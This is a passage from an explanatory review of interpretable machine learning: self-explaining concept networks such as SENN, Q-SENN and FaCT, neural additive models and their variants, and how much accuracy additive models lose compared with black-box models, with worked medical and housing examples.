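Günther and colleagues repeated the 2019 distance test with a smaller perturbation limit of 0.2 per pixel. With an ordinary SENN (98.89% accuracy), attacked images came about as close to another class as images of the same class normally are to each other. With VSiamSENN (99.03% accuracy), attacked images stayed much further from other classes, and the attack rarely succeeded. This is good evidence that training can stabilise concepts on MNIST. It may also make them less informative, because if every 7 receives nearly the same concept values, a reader learns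 little from the explanation beyond the fact that the image looks like a 7.

The stability penalty takes too much computation on larger images, and Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, could not run the original SENN on their driving photographs. Their earlier version, M-SENN, reduced the computation by measuring slopes from a middle layer of an object detector instead of from the pixels. It also replaced the decoder with a smaller network, but its concepts were hard to read on street scenes.

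C-SENN adds contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples. One loss makes concept values more similar across scenes that call for the same driving action. Another compares each photograph with a copy in which noise covers everything outside the detected objects. Each concept should have similar values for both versions, and different concepts should not duplicate one another.

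Sawada and Nakamura trained models on 16,802 photographs from BDD-OIA, a dataset that labels whether a car can go forward, stop, turn right or turn left. They measured performance by the F1 score, averaged over the four actions. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. C-SENN scored 0.618 and M-SENN scored 0.539. A concept bottleneck model, which learns its concepts from human labels, scored 0.610.

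C-SENN's 21 concepts had little correlation with the dataset's 21 human-labelled ones, such as "green light". Sawada and Nakamura suggest that the unfamiliar concepts might offer new insights. One concept responded to the right side of each object, which could help in deciding whether to turn right. But they inferred this from saliency maps, so interpreting the network's built-in explanation required a post-hoc method.

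Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, address how to display concepts. Their system, VisCoIN, uses a small additional network to translate concept values into the latent space of an image generator already trained on similar pictures. A user can multiply one concept by up to about four and watch what changes in the picture. In one example, this made a bird's red eye larger.

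VisCoIN's accuracy was 79.44% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, compared with 80.56% for the opaque network it was built on. On a dataset of 196 car models, VisCoIN's accuracy was 79.89%, compared with 82.28% for the opaque network. To test whether a concept changes different pictures in the same way, Parekh and colleagues generated images with the concept turned up and turned off, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was right 85% of the time on average on new bird images, compared with 72.6% for FLINT, an earlier concept-based network.

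They tested faithfulness by setting the most relevant concepts to zero, regenerating the image and classifying it again. On birds, the median probability of the predicted class fell by 0.251 at their lowest relevance threshold, but by only 0.034 when the same number of random concepts were removed. Some concepts still mixed properties, such as one that increased both squinting and beards in face photographs. We can't tell from the picture alone whether the concept itself combines the two or the generator tends to produce them together.

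### Two designs that reach ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and is a much better guide to practical accuracy than MNIST. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) extended self-explaining networks to ImageNet by giving up relevance scores that depend on the input. Instead, each concept counts for a class, counts against it or has no effect. All nonzero weights have the same size, and a class uses about five of the 50 learned concepts.

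The method starts with an ordinary trained network, selects 50 of its features and fits a final layer that uses few of them. It then sets small weights in that layer to zero and rounds the rest to a common positive or negative value. It retrains the earlier layers with these weights fixed, so that the features adapt to them, and repeats the cycle. Because several classes share each feature with equal weight, a feature is less likely to become a detector for a single class.

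With ResNet-50, Q-SENN scored 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. On CUB, Q-SENN scored 85.9% and the ordinary network 86.7%. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which each species appears against a typical background during training but not during testing. Q-SENN did much better there, scoring 67.3% compared with 39.4% for the ordinary network. Sparsity seems to explain much of this gain, since an earlier model from the same group, with few but unrounded weights, scored 64.1%.

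The 50 concepts have no names at first. Norrenbrock and colleagues propose names using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They acknowledge that only experiments with people can show whether the explanations are understandable.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) keeps weights that depend on the input and makes the whole path from pixels to prediction traceable. It is built from B-cos layers, which have no biases and scale each weighted sum according to how closely the input lines up with the weights. For any one input, each layer is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix, and the matrices for successive layers multiply into a single matrix.

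Between two layers they insert a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations at each position in the image as a combination of a few concepts from a list of 8,192 or 16,384. Later layers receive only this reconstruction, so no information can bypass the concepts. The logit for a class, its total before conversion to a probability, is then

logit = Σₖ (contribution of concept k)

A concept's contribution is its activation times its weight in the combined table, summed over all positions in the image. The same calculation divides a concept's activation among the pixels. In one image of a school bus, a "yellow" concept from an early layer contributed 4.3% of the logit.

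Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Processing 50,000 images took at most 112 seconds instead of 104.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues devised the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images. They use DINOv2, a separate vision model, to describe the pixels that activate the concept, and calculate how similar these descriptions are across images. They then subtract the similarity for randomly highlighted pixels, so a meaningless concept scores about zero. In one layer of a DenseNet, the B-cos network's own channels scored 0.11 on average, while FaCT's concepts scored 0.39. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the averages were 0.09 and 0.37.

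Thirty-eight volunteers also rated concepts from 1 to 5 for interpretability, based on the ten images that activated each one most. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the B-cos channels. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. Every volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. Some concepts still received low ratings, and the study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the model would do.

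The exact sum is not enough to show that FaCT's contributions are meaningful, because misleading scores can also add up to the right output. Better evidence is that deleting concepts in order of their contribution reduced logits and accuracy faster than using the orderings from two standard importance measures. In early layers, much of the sudden drop came from deleting a few concepts that were active in every image and probably encode an average activation pattern. FaCT's ordering still did best when the researchers kept those concepts, but a concept that is always present explains little about a particular image.

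The two designs keep different parts of the original definition.

| SENN condition | Q-SENN | FaCT |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2: a suitable sum | Kept | Kept |
| P3: steady relevance scores | Met automatically, because the weights are constant | Dropped |
| P4: readable concepts | Encouraged by training, with names suggested by CLIP | Encouraged by sparsity, with ratings from volunteers |
| P5: few concepts | Kept, with 50 in total and about five per class | Dropped, with thousands in total, though far fewer account for most of a prediction |

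Neither Q-SENN nor FaCT limits how fast the concept values change with the input. Q-SENN's constant weights don't protect it, since the 2019 attack succeeded against PrototypeDL, which also had constant weights. FaCT's sparse autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest concepts at each position, so a tiny change in the image can replace one concept in the explanation with another.

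## How does a neural additive model work?

A neural additive model (NAM) gives each feature a fixed curve, whereas a self-explaining network's weights change with the input. Together, the curves therefore describe the NAM for every input.

### A sum of curves

NAMs belong to an older family called generalized additive models (GAMs), which have the form

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

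Here x₁ to x_D are the D features of one example, y is the quantity to predict, and E[y | x] is its expected value given those features. Each f is a shape function, and β₀ is a constant called the intercept. If every shape function is a straight line and g returns its input unchanged, the model is an ordinary linear regression.

The link function g connects the sum to the prediction. For a quantity such as rent, g usually leaves its input unchanged, so the sum is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y | x] is a probability p, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can be any number, so the usual link is the log-odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The model adds the contributions on the log-odds scale and turns the total s into a probability with the inverse, p = 1/(1 + e^−s), as in the example of the handwritten 7.

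The curves matter when a feature's effect isn't linear. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) fitted an additive model to 1,030 concrete samples. Strength depended almost linearly on the amount of cement, but the curves for water and age bent in complicated ways. A linear model's slopes would have been misleading for those two features.

### Fitting the curves one at a time

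The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in 1986 and built the curves from smoothing splines. A spline is a weighted sum of simple fixed curves, so fitting it means choosing the weights. To stop a spline from following every random fluctuation in the data, the fitting procedure minimises

prediction error + λ · Σᵢ ∫ [fᵢ″(x)]² dx

The second derivative fᵢ″ measures how sharply a curve bends. A large λ forces each curve towards a straight line, and a small λ lets it follow the data closely.

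The data contain only the total, so Hastie and Tibshirani needed a way to divide it among the features. Their algorithm, backfitting, starts with every curve at zero and fits f₁ to y. It then fits f₂ to the residuals y − f₁(x₁), the part of y that the first curve failed to predict, and continues through the features. After the last one, it discards f₁ and fits a new f₁ to the residuals left by all the other curves. It refits each curve in turn this way until the curves stop changing. If larger flats tend to be further from the station, the first curve for area will be too flat, because the algorithm fitted it before accounting for distance. Later rounds correct it.

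Lou and colleagues compared splines with decision trees. A tree that uses one feature splits its range at a few thresholds, such as an area of 40 square metres, and returns a fixed value for each interval, so its curve looks like a staircase. They found that gradient boosting worked best. Like backfitting, it cycles through the features and fits residuals, but it adds a small correction to the existing curve instead of replacing it. Each correction was the average of 100 small trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, a technique called bagging.

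On eleven real datasets, with errors scaled so that the spline model's average is 1, linear and logistic regression had an average error of 1.45 and the best tree-based additive model had 0.95. Random forests, which can combine features freely, had 0.84. Most of the improvement over a linear model therefore came from fitting a curve to each feature rather than from combining features.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is the best-known model of this type. It can contain millions of trees, but the trees for each feature add up to a single step-shaped curve, so a person can read the curve instead of the trees.

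### One small network per feature

Agarwal and colleagues replaced the trees with neural networks. In a NAM, each feature has its own network, which takes one number and returns one number. The model adds these outputs and the intercept, then applies the inverse link. The networks do not connect to each other before the sum, so none of them can respond to a combination of features. Training computes one loss from the final prediction and adjusts all the networks together at every step, so it does not need to cycle through the features.

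They tried two designs for the feature networks. One has three hidden layers with 64, 64 and 32 ordinary ReLU units. The other has a single layer of 1,024 units of a new type, the exp-centered or ExU unit, which they invented because real data often contain sudden jumps. In their model of Californian house prices, for example, the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. An ExU unit computes

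h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

where training sets the weight w and the position b, and f is a ReLU with a maximum output, usually 1. If w = 4, then e^w is about 55, and the output climbs from 0 to 1 while x increases by only 0.018. An ordinary unit would need a weight of 55 to make the same jump. Agarwal and colleagues also start training with w around 3 or 4, so that the curve is jagged from the outset.

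The test of the new units used 100 evenly spaced values of x, each with a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and 100 yes-or-no labels drawn with that probability. The ReLU network learned a fairly smooth curve even after 10,000 passes through the data, while the ExU network followed the jumps much more closely. But this dataset contains no pattern, so the test measures how well a network can memorise noise, which is a risk on real data.

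Agarwal and colleagues therefore use four methods to restrain the curves:

- Dropout switches off random units inside each feature network during training.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- The output penalty is the average of the squared contributions, which keeps a curve near zero unless the data support an effect.
- Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks at random, which encourages correlated features to share the credit.

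The loss, with the two kinds of dropout applied during training, is

average of [prediction error + λ₁ · (1/D) Σ f_d(x_d)²] + λ₂ · (weight decay)

An automated search chose the strength of each method separately for each dataset. It used feature dropout on only one of the five.

After training, each curve is centred on zero by subtracting its mean, and the means are added to the intercept. A contribution above zero then means that the feature raises the score relative to its average effect. A user can also delete a whole curve without changing the average score.

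Finally, they train many NAMs on different random splits of the data and combine them, using 20 for each test in their accuracy comparison. Their plots overlay the curves of 100 models as thin lines, with shading that shows how much data supports each part. Where the lines spread apart, the data do not determine the curve precisely, usually because examples are scarce there.

### How accurate are they?

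Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with simpler and more complex models on four datasets. The tasks were to predict deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II), credit card fraud, Californian house prices and credit scores (FICO). Higher is better in the first two columns. The last two show prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Fraud (AUC) | Housing (error) | FICO (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
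| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (unrestricted boosted trees) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The NAM and the EBM perform too similarly to separate on any of these datasets. Both clearly beat linear models on three of the four. The additive form reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. On MIMIC-II the NAM did about as well as the unrestricted network, but on housing its error was 14% higher. A likely reason is that the value of a location depends on the interaction between latitude and longitude.

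The AUC columns may show the ordinary AUC defined earlier, although the paper describes them as areas under the precision-recall curve, which is a different measure. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, measured a NAM both ways on MIMIC-III, a related intensive-care dataset, and got 0.776 for the ordinary AUC and 0.323 for the area under the precision-recall curve. The MIMIC-II figures look much more like the ordinary AUC.

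The ExU units have held up less well than the rest of the design. Even in the original experiments, the search selected them only for MIMIC-II and fraud, and selected ordinary ReLU networks for housing, FICO and COMPAS. ExU units helped on fraud (0.980 against about 0.974), but on MIMIC-II they gave jumpier curves with about the same accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary ReLU units tended to do better in practice in follow-up work. For example, *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLU networks with the original 64, 64 and 32 units.

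Other researchers have found NAM curves too jagged to read. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) changer or not?*, compared five kinds of additive model on twelve datasets, using default or recommended settings. On census data, the NAM overfitted and produced extremely jagged curves, which the researchers could not fix without intensive tuning. The EBM was the most accurate interpretable model on all five regression tasks. Bouchiat and colleagues tested the original NAM on noisy data generated from known curves. Its curve jumped around the true, smooth quadratic, and it showed an effect for another feature that had none. Their version of the NAM produced smoother curves and was more accurate on MIMIC-III (an AUC of 0.796 against 0.776), so some of the original's jumps were probably noise.

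Since NAMs are no more accurate than EBMs, the main argument for NAMs is flexibility. A NAM can learn several related tasks at once by combining a shared set of networks into separate curves for each task. Agarwal and colleagues know of no easy way to do the same with EBMs. They tested the shared model on six artificial tasks that differed only in the effect of one feature. With 2,500 training examples, its average squared error was 34% lower than that of separate NAMs.

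### From three curves to one probability

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The model uses boosted trees instead of neural networks, but a reader interprets its curves the same way. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, and the model also included ten terms for pairs of features.

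The example below uses an 86-year-old patient with asthma and a temperature of 41.6 °C, and assumes that all the other terms add up to zero. The baseline and the contributions for age and temperature follow the published model, but the exact figure for asthma is invented.

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | 41.6 °C | +1.00 |
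| Asthma | Yes | −0.30 |
| Total | | −1.15 |

To get each contribution, the reader finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis of the curve and reads off the height. The total of −1.15 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.15), or about 0.24. The baseline alone would give 0.10, which is close to the share of patients in the data who died.

Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, but not as probabilities. Asthma's contribution of −0.30 lowers this patient's predicted risk from 0.30 to 0.24, but it would lower the risk of a patient at the baseline from 0.10 to 0.08. In both cases it multiplies the odds of death by 0.74.

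### The asthma curve

The minus sign for asthma is real, but it looks wrong because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Researchers had already found this pattern in the mid-1990s, in a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

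The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the rule to decide who needed a hospital bed could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might have learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could simply change the weight for asthma.

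Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later. Their model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, which was visible in its asthma graph. Other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

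An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the worked example, deleting the term raises the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.30, and changing its value from −0.30 to +0.30 raises the probability to 0.37. The other curves stay the same. The data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment, so they can't show how high the new value should be, and the expert has to set it from medical knowledge.

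Agarwal and colleagues suggest a similar edit for the COMPAS data, where their NAM predicted a higher risk of reoffending for Black defendants. They recommend keeping race in the model during training and then setting its curve to zero. If engineers remove race before training, correlated features may absorb its effect, which would make the bias harder to find.

### What a curve does and does not show

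A shape function gives the exact amount the model adds to its score for each value of a feature. If a patient's recorded temperature changes from 41.6 to 38 °C and no other feature changes, the score changes by the difference between the heights of the temperature curve at those two values.

The curve doesn't show what would happen to the patient if a doctor brought the fever down. Agarwal and colleagues state that NAMs, like all GAMs, are not causal models, and that the plots do not explain why the model learned a particular shape. The shape also depends on which other features are in the model, as with the duplicated area column in the rent example.

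Bends and dips in their curves for MIMIC-II can have very different causes. Patients with AIDS have a lower predicted risk of dying in intensive care. Doctors thought this was probably correct, because AIDS is relatively treatable and a patient admitted for it was not admitted for something worse. Predicted risk falls at very high levels of bilirubin, a waste product in the blood, probably because those patients start to receive dialysis and other critical care. The curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood dips suddenly at 332 because of how missing values were handled. Most patients never had the test, and someone had filled in their missing values with the average, which was 332. These patients were often healthier, so the model learned to predict low risk at that value.

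Caruana and colleagues found a similar oddity in the pneumonia data. Their curve for heart rate barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When they checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range, because the dataset listed those rates as 0, meaning normal. The model would still have used that part of the curve for any new patient whose actual heart rate was entered as a number in that range.

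## How do additive models handle interactions, many features and images?

A shape function is easy to read because it depends on only one feature, but this also limits what an additive model can learn. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, illustrate the problem with artificial data in which one feature's effect is a wave, and a second feature can turn the wave upside down. The wave is upside down in half of the examples, so the two versions cancel out on average. A NAM trained on these data learned a nearly straight line.

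### Adding pairs of features

The usual remedy is to add terms that depend on two features:

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A model of this form is a GA²M, a generalized additive model plus interactions. A heat map can show each pair term exactly, with the two features as axes and the colour at each point showing the contribution.

For example, the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals depends on the type of day. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) found that rentals peaked at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days but stayed steady through the afternoon on other days. Adding pairs of features to their model reduced its squared error from 0.387 to 0.127. The heat map for hour and working day, together with a single curve for temperature, explained 84% of the variation in rentals.

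Including every pair soon becomes impractical. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If each pair had its own network of the size common in NAMs, the pairs alone would need more than 31 million weights.

### Choosing which pairs to include

One way to choose pairs of features is to fit the single-feature curves first, then look for pairs that explain the remaining errors. FAST, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues published in 2013, does this with a very crude model of each pair. It splits each feature at one threshold, which gives four regions, and predicts the average remaining error in each. It then ranks the pairs by how much the best split reduces the error.

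LA-NAM, Bouchiat and colleagues' Bayesian version of the NAM, instead uses the mutual information between two features, which measures how much learning the true shape of one feature's curve would reduce uncertainty about the other's. The highest-scoring pairs get their own terms in a second round of training.

Enouen and Liu's sparse interaction additive network (SIAN) can also include larger groups of features. They first train an ordinary network, then use a method called Archipelago to measure how strongly features interact in it. To avoid testing every group, they consider a larger group only if at least half of its subsets have strong effects. Finally, they train an additive model with one small network for each selected feature or group.

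A model can also choose its features during training. Kishimoto and colleagues fix the number of curves and heat maps in advance. The input to each curve starts as a weighted average of all the features, and the weights gradually concentrate until only one feature remains. Each heat map gets its two features in the same way. NODE-GAM, an earlier additive model built from decision trees trained by gradient descent, chooses the features for its trees in a similar way.

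Kishimoto and colleagues tested this on six classification datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. With 5,000 features, about 12.5 million pairs are possible, but their two larger models used only 500 curves and 500 pairs. On each dataset, the better of the two larger models was at most 1.8 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary neural network or XGBoost, whichever was more accurate. Logistic regression beat all of these models on two datasets, so interactions mattered little there.

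When the model could use only a few features, choosing them during training worked much better than choosing them beforehand. On recordings of spoken letters, a NAM with 50 features reached 92.6% accuracy when it selected them during training, and 74.7% when the researchers picked the 50 features with the highest individual mutual information with the answer. A likely reason is that many of the top-ranked features carried the same information.

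### Sharing curves among many features

Even without pairs, a separate network for every feature becomes expensive. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, build all the curves from one shared set of basis functions:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σₖ aᵢₖ hₖ(xᵢ)

A single network takes one number and returns the values of all the basis functions h₁, h₂ and so on, usually 100 of them. Each feature has its own weights aᵢₖ. For example, if h₁ rises steadily and h₂ levels off, one feature's curve might be 2h₁ + h₂ and another's 3h₂ − h₁. The reader still sees one curve per feature and doesn't need to look at the basis functions.

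Each new feature adds about 6,400 weights to a typical NAM but about 100 to a Neural Basis Model (NBM), which also has a shared network of about 63,000 weights. The two models are therefore roughly the same size at ten features, but the NBM is much smaller at a thousand.

Radenovic and colleagues argue that the number of basis functions needs to grow only in proportion to log D, where D is the number of features. Going from 100 features to 10,000 would double the number of basis functions. The argument assumes that the curves come from a bounded family of sufficiently regular functions and that the data distribution is well behaved. They present it as a heuristic, and in practice recommend 100 basis functions for single features and another 200 for pairs.

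Their largest test had 146,016 features, each measuring how prominent one word was in a newsgroup article. An NBM needed 18 million weights and processed about 9,000 articles per second, while a NAM needed 984 million weights and processed 23. Most words are absent from any one article, so the shared network can compute the basis functions for "absent" once and reuse them. The NBM assigned 84.5% of the articles to the right newsgroup, almost as many as an ordinary network (84.9%).

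NBMs can also include pairs of features. On a dataset of forest types, accuracy was 73.7% with single features, 89.1% with pairs and 96.3% with triples, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. But Radenovic and colleagues do not consider the version with triples interpretable, because functions of three features are hard to draw.

They conclude that pairs are enough to match or beat black-box models on six of their seven datasets. This somewhat overstates their results, because they ran no pairwise model on the newsgroup data, and on Californian house prices XGBoost's error was 7% lower than the pairwise NBM's.

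NODE-GAM performs about as well as these models. Single-feature NBMs beat it on seven of eight further datasets, but Radenovic and colleagues describe the differences as marginal.

### What are the features of an image?

An additive model can use pixels as its features. When Kishimoto and colleagues did this with small pictures of clothing, a NAM classified 86.3% correctly, compared with 91.0% for an ordinary network. However, curves for single pixels are no easier to interpret than a regression on pixels.

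Radenovic and colleagues therefore used a separate network to turn each bird photograph into 278 scores for properties such as "orange legs", "striped wings" and "needle-shaped beak". They passed the photograph through a large image network, applied a classifier for each property at every position in a 14-by-14 grid, and kept the highest score for each property. They trained the classifiers on the CUB bird dataset, in which people had labelled these properties. The NBM then learned a curve for each score.

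With pairs, the NBM identified 77.7% of the CUB photographs correctly, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary network. On a harder dataset with 1,486 species, the figures were 46.8% and 45.8%. But the ordinary network also received only the 278 scores, so these results don't show that an additive model can match a network trained on the photographs themselves. Parekh and colleagues and Norrenbrock and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the CUB photographs, and these were more accurate. The training set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but the 278 scores probably leave out useful information.

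As with the concepts of a self-explaining network, the curves can't show whether the "striped wings" score really responds to striped wings.

### Letting a contribution depend on context

Xiong and colleagues' Neural Additive Experts (NAEs) keep one contribution per feature but let it depend on the other features. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and each expert learns its own curve. The contribution is a weighted average of these curves:

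oᵢ = Σₖ rᵢₖ(x) gᵢₖ(xᵢ)

The weights rᵢₖ are never negative, add up to 1 and depend on the whole input x. Each feature's contribution therefore lies between its lowest and highest expert curves, and its plot shows this range as a band. In the house-price model, for instance, the band for longitude is wide between −120 and −119, where a house at a given longitude can be on the coast or far inland.

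A penalty λ on the differences between experts narrows the band. Xiong and colleagues measure the result with an additivity score. The score is the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that is explained by the feature's own value, averaged over all features, and it equals 1 for an ordinary additive model.

| Penalty λ | Additivity score | Error on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
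| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

In the main experiments, λ was 0.1, which gave an additivity score of 0.562 and an error of 0.451. The error is close to XGBoost's 0.443, but almost half of the variation in an average feature's contribution comes from other features. The bands show how much a contribution can vary, but not why it takes a particular value for a particular house. An NAE in this range resembles a self-explaining network, whose relevance scores also depend on the whole input.

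Wang (2025), in *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models*, adds a product of curves to the usual sum:

f(x) = Πᵢ mᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ)

The product can represent interactions among all the features with only two curves per feature. But to see how one feature affects the output, a reader has to multiply its curve mᵢ by the values of all the other curves in the product. Wang draws each feature's effect ten times, for different values of this multiplier, and acknowledges that the explanation is only "semi-global". The model was more accurate than NAMs and NBMs, especially at predicting quantities rather than classes.

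### Making the heat maps simpler

An exact heat map can still be hard to read if it contains many irregular patches. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill or valley, shaped like a two-dimensional bell curve that can be rotated and can have a different width on each side. The model chooses the feature pairs during training, much as Kishimoto and colleagues' models do.

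In a model of survival on the Titanic, one hill raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, and one valley lowers it for older passengers in third class. For one passenger, the baseline is −0.010 and the three terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Together they add up to −1.920 in log-odds, a survival probability of about 13%.

On bicycle rentals, BAM with 15 terms had an error of 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the EBM with single-feature curves and 49.4 for the EBM with pairs. On house prices, BAM did worse than the single-feature EBM (0.589 against 0.550), so a few simple hills work well only when a few simple interactions matter.

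### Measuring additivity in an ordinary network

Instead of restricting the architecture, Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, measures how much the features interact in an ordinary network and penalises it during training. The measurement takes two examples, x and x̃, and swaps their values for feature i:

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x̃ᵢ) − f(x̃ with xᵢ) + f(x̃)

Suppose a model predicts a flat's rent by multiplying its area by a local price per square metre. A 50-square-metre flat at 10 euros rents for 500 euros, and an 80-square-metre flat at 14 euros rents for 1,120. With the areas swapped, the rents are 800 and 700. Subtracting the swapped rents from the original ones gives Q = 500 − 800 − 700 + 1,120 = 120. In an additive model, Q is zero because every contribution appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Di Cecco also proves that if Q is zero for every feature and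 every pair of possible inputs, the model is additive.

Another way to detect an interaction is to calculate how the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. This doesn't work for ReLU networks, whose slopes change only at the boundaries between regions. Q compares points that may be far apart, so it can detect interactions across these boundaries.

The penalty is λ times the average of Q². On California house prices, a small penalty (λ = 0.1) removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing almost all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. The network had therefore learned many interactions that barely improved its accuracy and a few that improved it a lot.

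The amount of interaction a feature had early in training only weakly predicted how much remained under the penalty, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 over 20 training runs. This is a reason to be cautious about methods such as SIAN, which select interactions by their strength in an unrestricted network. The evidence is indirect, though, because Di Cecco measured interaction for each feature rather than each pair of features.

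### How much accuracy does an additive model lose?

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, but their advantage narrowed over time.

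Xiong and colleagues' comparison on six datasets gives a better idea of how large the gap is. The table shows the best result in each group of models.

| Dataset (measure) | Single-feature curves | Curves and pairs | NAE | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error, lower is better) | 0.558 | 0.476 | 0.451 | 0.443 |
| Song release year (squared error, lower is better) | 85.09 | 79.01 | 78.66 | 76.21 |
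| MIMIC-II intensive care (AUC) | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| MIMIC-III intensive care (AUC) | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Credit card fraud (AUC) | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |

On the four classification tasks, models using only single-feature curves scored within 0.014 of the best black box. On the other two tasks, their error was 26% and 12% higher than the best black box's, and adding feature pairs reduced these gaps to 7% and 4%.

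Additive models can be more accurate than ordinary networks when data are scarce, because a model that cannot represent interactions won't learn false ones from noise. Di Cecco compared several exactly additive models with an ordinary network on six datasets of 506 to 20,433 examples, and the best additive model did better than the network on three. Its squared error was about half the network's for predicting concrete strength, but 20% higher for house prices. On two small medical datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, every additive model did better than the ordinary network.

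Adding interactions doesn't always improve predictions on larger datasets either. Enouen and Liu found that single-feature curves best predicted the energy use of household appliances from 19,735 examples, and that adding interactions increased the error. But an ordinary network beat additive models with interactions among up to five features at predicting song release years and on a physics dataset of 11 million examples.

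### How many plots would a person have to inspect?

The number of plots depends more on how a model selects its terms than on which kind of curve it uses.

| Model and data | Features | Curves | Heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAM, house prices | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| NAE, house prices | 8 | 8, each with a band | 0 |
| BAM, bicycle rentals | 13 | 0 | 15 |
| EBM with default pairs, bicycle rentals | 13 | 13 | 65 |
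| Kishimoto and colleagues' larger models | 561–5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| NBM with all pairs, bird photographs | 278 | 278 | 38,503 |
| NBM, newsgroup articles | 146,016 | 146,016 | 0 |

At one minute per plot, the bird model would take about 646 hours to inspect, or 16 working weeks. This underestimates the work, because the model also multiplies each term by a different weight for each of 1,486 species, which adds more than 57 million weights.

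Explaining one prediction takes less effort, since a user can sort the terms by contribution and read only the largest. But people could spot the misleading effect of asthma in Caruana and colleagues' model because they could look through all its graphs before anyone used it on patients. Someone checking a model with 38,000 heat maps would have to choose which ones to read.

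## Why can equally accurate additive models show different effects?

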